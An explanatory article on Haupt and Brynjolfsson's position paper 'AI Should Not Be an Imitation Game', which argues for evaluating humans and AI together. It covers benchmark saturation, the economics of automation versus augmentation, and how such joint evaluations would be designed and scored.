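# "AI Should Not Be an Imitation Game: Centaur Evaluations": Haupt and Brynjolfsson's case for testing humans and AI together

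## What does the paper argue, and what is it arguing against?

Researchers usually test an AI model by giving it a task to do alone and grading the output. In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) argue that the machine learning community "should increasingly use" tests in which a person and an AI system solve the task together. They call such a test a centaur evaluation, after the half-human, half-horse creature. In their plain-language summary, they give the example of having many people do a writing or coding task with different AI models and comparing the results. The best model is the one whose users did best.

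The paper is a position paper, meaning that it defends a view about how a field should proceed and need not report new results. Haupt and Brynjolfsson presented it as a poster at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) on 16 July 2025, and it takes up sixteen pages of volume 267 of the *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research*. Later that year Haupt made the same case in a workshop talk, *A Case for Centaur Evaluations*, at NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference.

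The paper's premise, that a test works as an incentive as well as an exam, reflects Haupt and Brynjolfsson's background in economics. Erik Brynjolfsson directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab and was among the first researchers to measure what information technology adds to productivity. Andreas Haupt completed a doctorate at MIT in February 2025, under a committee split evenly between economists and computer scientists. He then moved to Stanford, where Brynjolfsson was one of his two advisers, according to the Foresight Institute's profile, *Andreas Haupt*. He has also worked on competition enforcement for the European Commission and the US Federal Trade Commission.

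### Benchmarks and the imitation game

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. GPQA, for example, is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The model picks an answer to each question, a program checks the answers against a key, and the score is the percentage right. The score doesn't measure whether a chemist would do better with the model than without it.

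Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) counted 190 different benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers released between January 2022 and November 2025, in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. Claims based on benchmark results increasingly influence regulation, investment and the deployment of models, according to Stanford HAI's policy brief *Validating Claims About AI*. Developers who want to show progress therefore have a reason to improve whatever the benchmarks measure. Haupt argues on the paper's project page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, that if researchers measure how language models perform on human tasks, they will make the models better at those tasks but no better at working with humans. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues make a broader argument by analogy with evolution in *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*. They argue that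 when one rule of selection dominates a field, ideas that do not fit the rule cannot survive.

The "imitation game" in the title comes from Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game for three players. An interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In the simpler version that became famous as the Turing test, the machine succeeds if a judge cannot tell it from a person. People take part only as a judge the machine must fool and a rival it must match, not as its collaborators.

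GPQA is not an imitation game in this strict sense, because a model gets credit for a correct answer however inhuman its working looks, and no one is trying to deceive anyone. But both measure the machine against people, and success in either means that the machine could take the person's place. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues made a parallel case at ICML a year after Haupt and Brynjolfsson. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026), they write that researchers conventionally count a problem as solved when the best system, working by itself, beats a human baseline.

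### The rival tradition, and the word "centaur"

Another line of thought in computing starts from a person with a problem. An early example is *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), in which the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider foresaw a "very close coupling" of people and computers. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, while machines did the routine work that prepares the way for decisions. Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, developed a similar idea in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report for the US Air Force's research office. A shorter version, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963), defined the aim as increasing a man's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it as well as he needs to, and find solutions. Engelbart's definition concerns what the person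 can do and includes no separate score for the machine.

Haupt and Brynjolfsson place themselves in this tradition, which emphasizes augmentation, whereas Turing's emphasizes automation. Automation means using AI to do a task in place of a person, and augmentation means using it to make a person better at a task or able to do new ones. The same software can do either. A law firm may have a model review contracts so that it no longer needs a junior lawyer, or the junior lawyer may use the model to find clauses that she would have missed. A benchmark that tests the model alone measures how ready it is for automation, but not how well it would augment a person's work.

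The term "centaur" for a partnership between a human and a computer comes from chess. Garry Kasparov lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, while he was world champion, and wondered whether the best players and the best machines might play better chess together. According to KMWorld's *From computer to centaur*, he met the grandmaster Veselin Topalov in June 1998 in the first game of "advanced chess", in which both players had computer help. KMWorld also credits Kasparov with the word "centaur", but the evidence for that is thin. In *centaur / reverse centaur*, a discussion on the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2026) traced the chess sense only as far back as December 2001, when one member of an internet newsgroup wrote of "Centaur/Advanced chess" and another asked what it was.

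The centaur is an even older image for a person joined to a machine. The novelist Booth Tarkington applied it to racing drivers and stunt pilots in 1929, and the newspaper columnist Max Lerner used it as a warning in 1969: "We don't want a new centaur, half-man, half-computer." Haupt and Brynjolfsson use the word in a hopeful sense, although chess engines are now so strong that a human partner may add nothing.

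### Three faults in testing models alone

The paper makes three arguments against testing AI alone: many benchmarks saturate, qualities that matter to users go unmeasured, and the scores reward systems that replace people. These arguments differ in how strongly they support testing humans and AI together.

A benchmark saturates when the best models all score about as high as anyone can, so that the order among them stops meaning much. GPQA had reached that state by May 2026, when Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) called it "clearly saturated". Akhtar and colleagues measured how common the condition is across 60 text-based benchmarks. For each one they took the gap between the best model's score, s₁, and the fifth-best model's, s₅, and divided it by the gap's standard error, a measure of how much the gap could vary by chance:

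R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

They then converted R into an index, S = exp(−R²), which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the leading models' scores get closer. They classed saturation as high when S was at least 0.7, which means a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached that level. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, but the difference was not statistically significant.

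The count of 29 depends on how Akhtar and colleagues estimate noise. When they calculate the standard error, they use the square root of the number of questions instead of the full number, so that a few enormous test sets do not dominate the comparison. Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90% on a test of 400 questions. Using 20 in place of 400 gives a standard error of about nine percentage points and an index of about 0.95, which is very high saturation. With all 400 questions, the standard error falls to about two points and the index to about 0.38, which is only moderate. When the team repeated the whole analysis with full question counts, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, though their order from least to most saturated barely changed. "Nearly half" is therefore a rough figure, but there is much less doubt that older solo benchmarks such as GPQA no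 longer separate the leading models.

A joint test could separate some of those models again. Two systems that each answer 95% of exam questions may differ a good deal in how much they help a trainee analyst, who has to describe the problem, follow the reply and decide whether to believe it. But saturation is an argument for harder tests of any kind, and adding a human partner is only one way to make a test harder. The Epoch AI newsletter recommends others that don't require a person, such as including images, lengthening the tasks, accepting answers that are difficult to grade, or setting problems that human experts cannot solve. Akhtar and colleagues add that saturation is not always bad news, since models that saturate a valid benchmark can now do the task it measures. A human partner could not raise the score on such a task. The pair could save time or effort, but this would show up only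 if the test measured it.

The complaint about unmeasured qualities is much more closely connected to joint testing. Haupt and Brynjolfsson's examples are interpretability (whether a person can understand why a system produced its output), helpfulness, grounding in the user's own situation, and the ability to work with someone who asks follow-up questions or needs to check the answer. Kulveit and colleagues add asking clarifying questions, expressing uncertainty honestly, adjusting to a partner's expertise, and teaching the partner something. Each of these depends partly on the person working with the system. An explanation that one reader can act on may be useless to another, and researchers cannot tell from a model's test answers alone whether it will help a particular reader.

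Testing a model alone and testing it with users can produce different rankings. Suppose model A gets 95 of 100 questions right, but its five errors look exactly like its correct answers, so users catch and fix only one. Model B gets 90 right but marks the answers that are uncertain, so users find and fix eight of its ten errors. If users leave the correct answers alone, A scores higher on the solo test, 95 to 90, but B scores higher on the joint test, 98 to 96. Kulveit and colleagues cite a real result of this type from 2021, in which Gagan Bansal and others found that training a model to be as accurate as possible on its own can make the human–AI team perform worse, because people find it hard to predict what a very complex model will do.

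Developers already accept this reasoning when they test for dangerous uses. As Kulveit and colleagues point out, a test of whether a chatbot could help someone design a biological weapon is a test of a human–AI team. Testing the model alone would greatly understate the danger.

The remaining complaint is that solo benchmarks reward building AI that replaces people. Developers can work on getting a model to finish a job unaided or on getting it to hand decisions to the user at the right moment. Only the first earns points on a solo benchmark, because the test has no user. Haupt writes on the project page, "We self-inflict automation on our society unnecessarily." This continues Brynjolfsson's warning in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that an excessive focus on human-like AI makes machines better substitutes for labour and so reduces workers' economic and political power.

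A joint test can show how much better a person does with the model than without it, which a solo test cannot. The joint score alone doesn't show this, because the pair will also score well if the model does the whole job while the person watches. The tester needs to compare the joint score with the person's unaided score and the model's solo score.

This complaint has the least direct evidence of the three. It holds only if benchmarks steer research and solo benchmarks steer it toward replacing people. Kulveit and colleagues support the first claim with the history of ImageNet, an image-recognition contest that shaped a decade of computer vision research. They support the second with economic reasoning but no measurements. A company that can sell software on the promise of a smaller payroll also has a motive to automate regardless of what benchmarks reward.

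### What the authors do not claim

Haupt and Brynjolfsson ask for more joint tests, but their proposal still depends on solo ones, because the project page recommends reporting the AI's score alone and the human's score alone next to the pair's score. Kulveit and colleagues are more explicit about when to use each kind of test. They write that a self-driving car plainly has to be tested without human help, and that solo benchmarks remain the efficient way to screen any model for basic ability. They would reserve tests with real participants mainly for systems close to release.

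Haupt and Brynjolfsson don't claim to have shown that joint tests work better. Their abstract presents an argument but no experimental results, and the project page describes their own centaur evaluations as "currently being prepared". The Stanford Digital Economy Lab says such tests are still rare because studies with human participants are expensive, slow, and harder to reproduce than automated benchmarks, and because many machine learning teams have little experience designing experiments on people.

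## Why would different benchmarks change who gains from AI?

The argument against testing AI alone rests on a chain of economic claims. Developers build what benchmarks reward. Benchmarks that test AI alone reward machines that can do a person's work, and such machines lower workers' pay and weaken their bargaining power. If researchers instead scored people and machines together, developers would build machines that make people more valuable. Economists have tested some of the claims about workers, but there is much less evidence on whether benchmarks influence what developers build.

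### The Turing Trap

In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson accepts that automation and augmentation both raise productivity, but argues that researchers, companies and governments all have stronger reasons to automate than is good for society. Copying a human ability is a convenient research project because a professor who assigns it to a graduate student knows that it is possible, since people already do it, and that it is useful. Managers find it easiest to swap a machine into one task and leave the rest of the business unchanged. Labour is also the largest item in almost every company's budget.

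The tax system adds to the bias. In 2021 the top US federal tax rate was 37% on wages but 20% on long-term capital gains. Brynjolfsson imagines two ventures that each use AI to make $1 billion in profit, one with a thousand employees and the other with none. Both owe corporate tax, but the one with employees also generates payroll and income taxes on their wages. Companies also ignore some of their effects on other people. An employer that lays people off doesn't pay for the harm to their families and towns, and one that trains its workers may lose them to a competitor.

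Brynjolfsson argues that skilled workers have power because an employer cannot own what they know, so it has to pay them well and listen to them. Once the same knowledge is in software, a company can own it, copy it and do without the workers. A government could in principle tax the owners and share out the proceeds, but people whom the economy no longer needs would have little power to stop later governments from cutting the payments. The "trap" is that people without power have no way to improve their position. He compares it to free trade, where economists expected the winners to compensate the losers, but the winners mostly did not.

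He also thinks that automation creates less value in the long run. If an inventor had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had unlimited clay pots and plenty of leisure, but no modern medicine. Most economic value since then has come from new goods and services.

One of his remedies is a new set of benchmarks for systems that "exceed anything that could be done by humans alone". A test of a machine working alone could fit that description. The centaur proposal is more specific because it includes a person in the test.

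### Substitutes, complements and demand

AI is a substitute for labour if better or cheaper AI reduces the demand for workers, and a complement if it increases that demand. Suppose a bookkeeper completes 20 sets of accounts a week and clients pay $50 for each, so her week's work is worth $1,000. If software can do the whole job for $10 a set, her employer has no reason to pay her more than $200 a week. If the software only finds errors, which lets her complete 40 sets, her week's work is worth $2,000 at the old price, and she can ask for a share of the extra $1,000.

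This result depends on clients wanting more accounts. Suppose a firm has ten bookkeepers who complete 200 sets of accounts a week, and the error-finding tool doubles what each of them can do. If local businesses still need only 200 sets, five bookkeepers are enough, and the firm can dismiss the other five. If lower prices attract new clients and raise demand to 600 sets, the firm needs fifteen bookkeepers.

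More generally, suppose that a tool multiplies each worker's output by a, and that prices fall in proportion to the labour each unit takes. Employment then changes by a factor of

a^(ε − 1)

where ε is the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Employment grows if ε is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. When output per worker doubles, an elasticity of 0.5 cuts ten jobs to about seven, and an elasticity of 1.5 raises them to about fourteen.

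Jet engines let each pilot carry far more passengers, but Brynjolfsson notes that demand for air travel rose so much that the number of pilots grew. Farming's share of jobs shrank instead, because people eat only so much, even when food gets cheaper. Agriculture employed 80% to 90% of American workers in the 18th century and employs less than 2% today, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*.

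A joint benchmark could measure whether a bookkeeper with AI goes from handling 20 sets of accounts to 40, but not whether clients want 200 sets in total or 600. If they want only 200, the tool with the best joint score could halve the number of bookkeepers.

### Whose skill does the machine replace?

A more basic objection is that the same change often automates some workers' tasks and augments other workers. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, three economists at the University of Toronto, argue in *Do we want less automation?* (*Science*, 2023) that automating some tasks can augment labour elsewhere. They explain their reasoning more fully in a Brookings policy brief, *The Turing Transformation* (2023).

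One of their examples is the London taxi. Drivers used to spend three or four years memorising the city's streets, and phones now give the same directions for free. Taxi drivers' wages fell, as Brynjolfsson would predict, but digital maps and ride-hailing apps also let almost anyone with a car do the job. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and by 2023 more than ten times as many people drove for Uber alone. That comparison probably exaggerates the growth in work, since it counts someone who drives a few hours a week the same as a full-time driver.

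The Brookings brief also has a formal model, adapted from one by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who shares many of Brynjolfsson's worries. Production takes two tasks, and output equals whichever of them gets done less:

Y = min(y₁, y₂)

The first task needs a rare skill, while anyone can do the second. In this example, one skilled worker and two unskilled workers each have two hours to work. The skilled worker spends an hour on each task and produces one unit, worth 1. She could earn 0.4 elsewhere, so her pay will be between 0.4 and 1. The unskilled workers cannot do the first task well enough for the industry to hire them, so each earns 0.4 elsewhere.

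Now suppose AI can do the skilled task for 0.25 per unit. Each of the three workers can then spend both hours on the easy task, which would produce two units. If splitting the tasks between worker and machine wastes, say, 40% of this, each worker produces 1.2 units, or 0.9 after paying for the AI. If employers compete for workers, each can earn up to 0.9. The unskilled workers more than double their income, and the skilled worker loses at most a little.

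Acemoglu's version has only skilled workers. With the same numbers, AI would replace output worth 1 with output worth 0.9, and nobody new would enter the industry. Employers could push down the skilled workers' pay by threatening to adopt the AI, even if no one adopted it.

The optimistic result depends on workers staying scarce. In the model, the industry can sell everything that three workers make without cutting its price. If demand were limited, the unskilled workers would compete for a few jobs, and pay would fall back toward 0.4. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb also leave open whether the owners of AI will have enough market power to keep the gains, which is close to what Brynjolfsson fears.

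A technology that augments people can also increase inequality. Computers and the internet did things that no human could do, so they count as augmentation. They made highly educated workers more productive but displaced people who did routine work in bookkeeping, offices and factories.

So the two labels do not separate technologies that are good for workers from those that are bad for them. Brynjolfsson had already conceded part of this, writing that most technologies do some of both and that much depends on how people deploy them. A narrower claim survives the objection, which is that workers lose bargaining power when their scarce skill becomes software that someone else owns. Other workers may gain if demand grows enough and the owners cannot capture all of the benefit. The objection also does not affect his point about taxes, because a tax system can favour machines over employees whatever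 the machines do.

Two centaur evaluations could therefore have opposite effects on inequality, depending on who takes part. A test with novices would favour tools that give many people a rare skill, as in the taxi example, while a test with experts would favour tools that add to the abilities of people who may already be well paid.

### Evidence from call centres and payrolls

The best-known study of AI assistance at work fits both accounts. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents who gained access to an AI assistant at different times. During conversations, the assistant suggested replies that agents could use or ignore. Access raised the number of problems agents resolved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became both faster and better, while the best agents became slightly faster but did slightly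 worse work. A 2023 draft of the paper put the average gain at 14% and the gain for novices at 34%.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb see this as an example of their point. The assistant automated the skilled part of the job, finding the right answer, and helped people who could already do the rest, explaining it politely. But the study also found signs that the assistant spread the best agents' habits to everyone else. This transfer of knowledge worries Brynjolfsson because the company's software now contains some of what made those agents valuable. The gain in problems resolved per hour also doesn't show whether the company will end up with more agents or fewer.

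The gains may not carry over to other call centres. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, found that AI improved agents' interactions with customers but not how well they resolved customers' problems. The AI also disrupted top agents' work.

Employment is a more direct test of whether substitutes hurt workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace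 with the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed occupations grew.

The study also separates occupations by how people use AI in them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes data that classify conversations as automating a task or augmenting the person doing it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the effects of both kinds of use, and of overall use, in a single regression. Where automating use was one standard deviation higher, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 10 percentage points more. Augmenting use had no clear relationship with young people's employment, but was associated with growth of about 2.4 percentage points among workers aged 41 to 49.

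This pattern is what Brynjolfsson's theory predicts, but the team does not claim that AI caused it. The gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed occupations shrinks from 18 points to 9 when they control for the share of workers with degrees. In a second sample of firms, it shrinks from 19 to 6, which is too small to distinguish from zero. It is unclear whether controlling for degrees is right, because AI may threaten graduates' jobs by doing what people learn in college. Exposed jobs also boomed during the pandemic and then declined, but they were back to about their earlier relative position by November 2022 and kept falling afterwards.

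National data raise a further doubt. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap for young workers was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, with a margin of error that includes zero. The two sources have similar figures for professional, information and financial services, and differ most on education, health care and public administration. Base pay has hardly diverged, though the salary data leave out bonuses and shares. So far, the apparent damage is that companies hire fewer young people, and there is little sign of the lower wages that the Turing Trap would also predict.

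Even if AI did cause the whole gap, we could learn little about benchmarks from it. Anthropic's data cover different uses of the same family of models, and nobody has to build a different model for each use. If who gains depends mostly on how employers deploy AI, changing how researchers score it may achieve little.

### Do developers follow benchmarks?

Haupt has since worked on the claim that benchmarks steer developers. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, treat a benchmark as a contract between a designer and an AI laboratory. The designer decides how much each test question counts toward the total score. The laboratory then decides how much to spend on improving its performance, and it dislikes spending money when the result is unpredictable. The designer wants the weights that do society the most good after allowing for the laboratory's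 costs and risk. For a single question, the best weight is

v* = xw / (x + rs)

Here w is the social value of better performance on the question, x is how readily performance responds to effort, s is how much the result varies by chance, and r is the laboratory's dislike of risk. If w and r are both 1, a question where performance is easy to improve and varies little by chance (x = 4, s = 1) should get a weight of 0.8, while one where performance is hard to improve and varies a lot by chance (x = 1, s = 4) should get 0.2. An ordinary benchmark would give both the same weight.

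The team estimated the three criteria for questions from a standard collection of multiple-choice benchmarks:

- **Social value** came from a survey of 1,500 workers, who rated how much they would like AI to automate particular tasks and how much human involvement they wanted to keep. A language model then matched each test question to the kinds of work that it draws on.
- **Improvability** came from versions of a small language model that differed in how much training they had received. The team estimated what it would cost to raise the chance of a correct answer through each of three kinds of training.
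- **Variance** came from eight training runs of an even smaller model that differed only in their random starting conditions.

By these measures, existing benchmarks match workers' wishes poorly. Only 6% of their weight fell on kinds of work where people welcomed AI both as a replacement and as a helper, and more than a quarter fell on work where they wanted little AI. For every mathematics question, the team found a general-knowledge question that fit workers' preferences better. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that these preferences leave out consumers, students and scientific users, and that the models they used are far smaller than leading ones.

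The model assumes that laboratories respond to scores, so it cannot show that they do. As evidence, the paper cites earlier studies of developers who published only their flattering results, trained on test questions or adjusted the format of their prompts. This behaviour is good evidence that developers care about scores, but it also shows that they can raise a score without building a different kind of system, and a laboratory could try similar tricks on a joint test. The analysis also uses only solo questions, so its results bear on how to reweight existing tests, not on what would happen if a person took part.

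Nobody seems to have shown that a joint benchmark redirected AI development. Haupt and Brynjolfsson predict that centaur evaluations would "refocus machine learning development toward human augmentation", but they give no example of this happening. Such tests are rare, so there have been few chances to observe it. Even a successful joint benchmark would mainly influence researchers. Managers would still want to cut their wage bills, and the tax system would still favour machines.

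A joint score also leaves developers a way to gain from automation. Suppose a model scores 70 alone and 80 when paired with a person. If the developer improves the model until it scores 90 alone, the pair can score 90 without the person contributing anything. The benchmark's designer could instead reward only the pair's advantage over the model alone, which starts at 10 points in this example. But a developer could then raise its score by making the model worse at working alone.

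## How does a centaur evaluation work?

The setup of a centaur evaluation determines what earns a high joint score. Haupt and Brynjolfsson say the designer must specify who the human is, what the interface allows, and how the scoring works. They treat keeping transcripts of the interaction as optional.

### The parts of the test

The organisers decide how the human participants are chosen and how much training they may have. In a "bring-your-own-human" test, each entrant supplies a partner for its model. This shows what a practised user can do with the model, but a laboratory could send its best engineer and win because of her skill. The organisers can prevent this by recruiting crowd workers and assigning them to models at random, but the test may then show only what people can do in their first hour with a model. The third option is to use an AI model to simulate the human.

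The interface determines what the person and the model can each see and do, and how they submit their work. A person has to explain less to a model that can open their files than to one in a chat window, so changing the interface can change the score even if the model stays the same. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish four kinds of collaboration and would measure each differently. For live work, such as programming together, they would look at turn-taking and whether the person can work steadily. If the AI drafts a document for someone to edit later, they would measure how much the quality improves and how easy the draft is to revise. If the AI recommends and a person decides, they would check whether the person overrides it at the right times. If the AI decides and a person supervises, they would count the errors caught and check whether the supervisor stays attentive.

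The scoring rule defines success and limits how many tokens (the small chunks of text that a model processes) and how much human time each human-AI pair can use. Without these limits, one pair might beat another just by working longer.

Success is hard to define. In τ-bench, an AI agent handles customer service for an airline or a shop, and a program checks whether the final database matches the expected one. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers. Of the conversations that the program marked as failures, these people judged 70.6% to be successes. They also judged 33% of the program's successes to be failures or only partly successful. Customers' judgments can be wrong too, since someone may be happy with a refund that the company's policy forbids. But a designer who uses only one measure could reach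 very different conclusions depending on which one they choose.

Transcripts help explain the scores. Two people may both score 80, one by correcting the model's draft and the other by pasting it in unread. Haupt and Brynjolfsson also want users to read other people's transcripts to learn better ways of working.

### Adapting old tests or building new ones

The easiest way to create a centaur evaluation is to let people work with the AI on an existing benchmark, which Haupt and Brynjolfsson call "centaurizing" it. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) did this with MMLU, a well-known set of multiple-choice exam questions. The study collected answers across 396 questions from people working alone, from two language models working alone, and from people who chatted with one of the models. A model's accuracy when working alone did not predict the accuracy of the people using it.

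An exam question is already fully stated, so a person can simply pass it to the AI. At work, people often have to decide what the problem is before they can ask for help, and a purpose-built task can include that step. *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) goes further, using programming problems built so that AI almost never solves them alone and people solve them much better with its help. Such a test can compare partners, but it can't show how often collaboration helps in ordinary work, because the designers chose tasks where it does help.

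Kulveit and colleagues suggest a first test somewhere between the two. Participants would work on real bug reports and requests from open-source software projects. The organisers would compare a person alone, an AI alone, a person and an AI working at the same time, and a person and an AI working at different times. They would record how many issues each group resolved, how good the code was, how long it took, and whether people accepted the right suggestions. They would also test participants without AI before and after the session, because someone who relies on the model might resolve more issues but learn less, which the joint score would not measure.

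### Reading the scores

Economists describe a business with a production function, which gives the output it can make from its capital and labour. Haupt and Brynjolfsson describe a human–AI team in the same way:

Y = f_i(K, L)

The team's score when it uses model i with K tokens of computing and L minutes of human time is Y = f_i(K, L). Setting L to zero gives the AI's score when it works alone, f_i(K, 0), and setting K to zero gives the human's score when working alone, f_i(0, L). The human's score alone should be the same for every i, because no model is used.

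Suppose that people have 30 minutes for a task and the models have 100,000 tokens. All the figures in this example are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 50 | 50 |
| AI alone | 70 | 60 |
| Team | 75 | 85 |
| Uplift over the human alone | 25 | 35 |
| Uplift over the AI alone | 5 | 25 |

A solo benchmark would put model A ten points ahead, but a centaur evaluation would put model B ten points ahead. Which kind of uplift matters depends on the decision. A person deciding whether to use model B cares about the 35 points it adds to her own score, while a company deciding whether to add a person to model B cares about the 25 points the person adds to the model's score.

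Synergy is a stricter standard than uplift over the human, because the team has to beat both the human alone and the AI alone. The amount of synergy is

f_i(K, L) − max[f_i(K, 0), f_i(0, L)]

Model A's team has a synergy of 5 points and model B's has 25. Suppose model C scores 90 alone but only 80 in a team, perhaps because people override its correct answers. Its uplift over the human is 30 points, more than model A's, but its synergy is −10. Its developer could truthfully advertise that model C raises people's scores by 30 points, even though the model scores higher without them.

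The production function also gives the marginal value of each input, which is how much the score changes with one more minute or one more token. If ten extra minutes raise model B's team from 85 to 88, each extra minute adds about 0.3 points. The first 30 minutes added an average of 0.83 points each, so using that average to plan a longer session would overestimate the gain.

Suppose also that another 100,000 tokens would raise the same team's score from 85 to 86. If a minute costs $1 and a million tokens cost $10, the extra minutes cost $3.33 per point and the extra tokens cost $1 per point. The team should therefore buy more tokens before buying more minutes. In this branch of economics, the best mix of inputs depends on their prices. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) applies the same economics to language models.

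The ranking can also change with the budget. Model A leads by ten points without human help, and model B leads by ten after 30 minutes of help. If both scores rose steadily over the half hour, they would be level at 15 minutes. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) similarly argues that a score at one fixed level of spending is not a satisfactory measure of an AI agent if more spending keeps improving the results. A centaur evaluation would ideally test several combinations of minutes and tokens, but each additional combination requires more participants.

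### When the better team isn't worth it

At $1 a minute, the person's half hour costs $30, and the tokens cost $1 in either case. A company can get a score of 70 from model A alone for $1, or a score of 85 from a person with model B for $31.

The person adds 25 points to model B, but the company gains only 15, because without her it would use model A. If v is the value of a point and w is the cost of a minute, the team is worth paying for when

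15v > 30w

With w at $1, the company should pay for the person only if each point is worth more than $2. At $3 a point, for example, the extra 15 points are worth $45, which justifies paying for the person. At $1 a point they are worth $15, and the company does better with model A alone.

Haupt and Brynjolfsson's economic motive is to make people more valuable, but by this calculation a model could win a centaur evaluation without saving anyone's job. The result changes if a person has to be involved anyway, for example because the law requires a doctor's signature. The company then pays for the half hour whichever model it uses, so model B is the better choice.

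### Where the participants would come from

Haupt and Brynjolfsson propose three existing channels for running centaur evaluations. One is crowd-work platforms, which can supply participants who all have the same interface and budgets. This gives the organisers the most control, but they may struggle to find people with specialised skills.

In an A/B test, a company randomly gives each user one of two models and compares the results. Users do their own work, so the tasks are realistic, and the company can record how much time and computing they use. But if everyone has some AI, the test doesn't measure what people would have achieved without it. A gradual release can, because people still waiting for the AI serve as a comparison group. Brynjolfsson's call-centre study used a gradual release in this way.

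The third channel is a competition with a leaderboard for human–AI teams. Other users and developers could learn what worked from the teams' shared transcripts. Entrants are likely to be unusually skilled and keen, so the top scores would show what such teams can achieve rather than typical performance.

According to Kulveit and colleagues, Haupt and Brynjolfsson also suggest randomised trials to measure the value of changing the inputs. Randomisation matters because people who find a task hard tend to spend longer on it. If participants chose their own hours, extra time could appear to lower their scores.

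### Cost and delay

The best evidence on the practical problems comes from people who have run similar experiments. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers about human uplift studies, which measure how access to AI changes people's performance. The 16 studies they discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. One researcher had studied legal work with law students because practising lawyers cost too much. Another said a study is "not a static benchmark that you can just re-run", so if a reviewer asks for results from a different model, the team has to recruit new people.

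Automated tests can now be expensive too. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports a cost of $40,000 for 21,730 runs of AI agents, covering nine models and nine benchmarks. Paying 110 people for two hours each would cost $4,400 at $20 an hour and $66,000 at $300 an hour. A study with crowd workers could therefore cost less than a large automated test, though it would probably cover fewer models. These figures leave out the researchers' time.

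Kulveit and colleagues would limit the cost by testing in three tiers. Developers would screen every model with solo benchmarks, use simulated participants while refining how a model works with people, and test systems close to release with real participants. They would also use real participants in a new field, to establish how well teams perform there. Kulveit and colleagues also want laboratories to share testing platforms, and point out that medicine already has a market for recruiting trial participants quickly.

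The tiers save money, but they can screen out the model that works best with people. In the invented example, a developer who used the solo benchmark to choose one model for further testing would pick model A and never find out that model B was the better partner. The first tier should therefore remove only models that are clearly too weak.

### Variation between people

Two people can get very different results from the same model. Riedl and Weidmann's *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2025) analysed data from 667 people and found that skill at working with AI is distinct from skill at solving problems alone. People who were better at understanding others' perspectives did better with AI, but not when working alone. Minutes of human time are therefore not interchangeable, although using L for all of them implies that they are.

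This variation makes small differences between models hard to detect. Suppose scores vary between people with a standard deviation of 20 points, and a study splits 110 people evenly between two models. The margin of error on the difference in average scores is then about 7.5 points. That is small enough to distinguish an average of 75 from an average of 85, but narrowing the margin to 2 points would take about 770 people per model.

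Kulveit and colleagues recommend designs in which each person uses both models, so that differences between people largely cancel out. If people's scores with the two models correlate at 0.7, the same 110 participants give a margin of error of about 3 points. Organisers have to vary which model comes first, because people improve with practice. The researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed also suggested measuring participants' experience with AI, balancing it between groups, or giving everyone introductory training.

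Some of the variation between participants is itself a finding. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people from four countries use an AI agent for τ-bench's shopping tasks. In the United States, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the team accounted for age, education and experience with AI. Averaging over all participants would hide this difference, and so would recruiting only the first group.

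### Can anyone repeat the result?

Human studies are hard to repeat because both the AI models and the people using them change. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model began refusing more requests while the researcher's team was preparing its study, and that the earlier version was no longer available. People also get better at using AI, so the same experiment could produce a different result six months later. The interviewees want developers to guarantee access to a fixed version of a model for as long as a study lasts.

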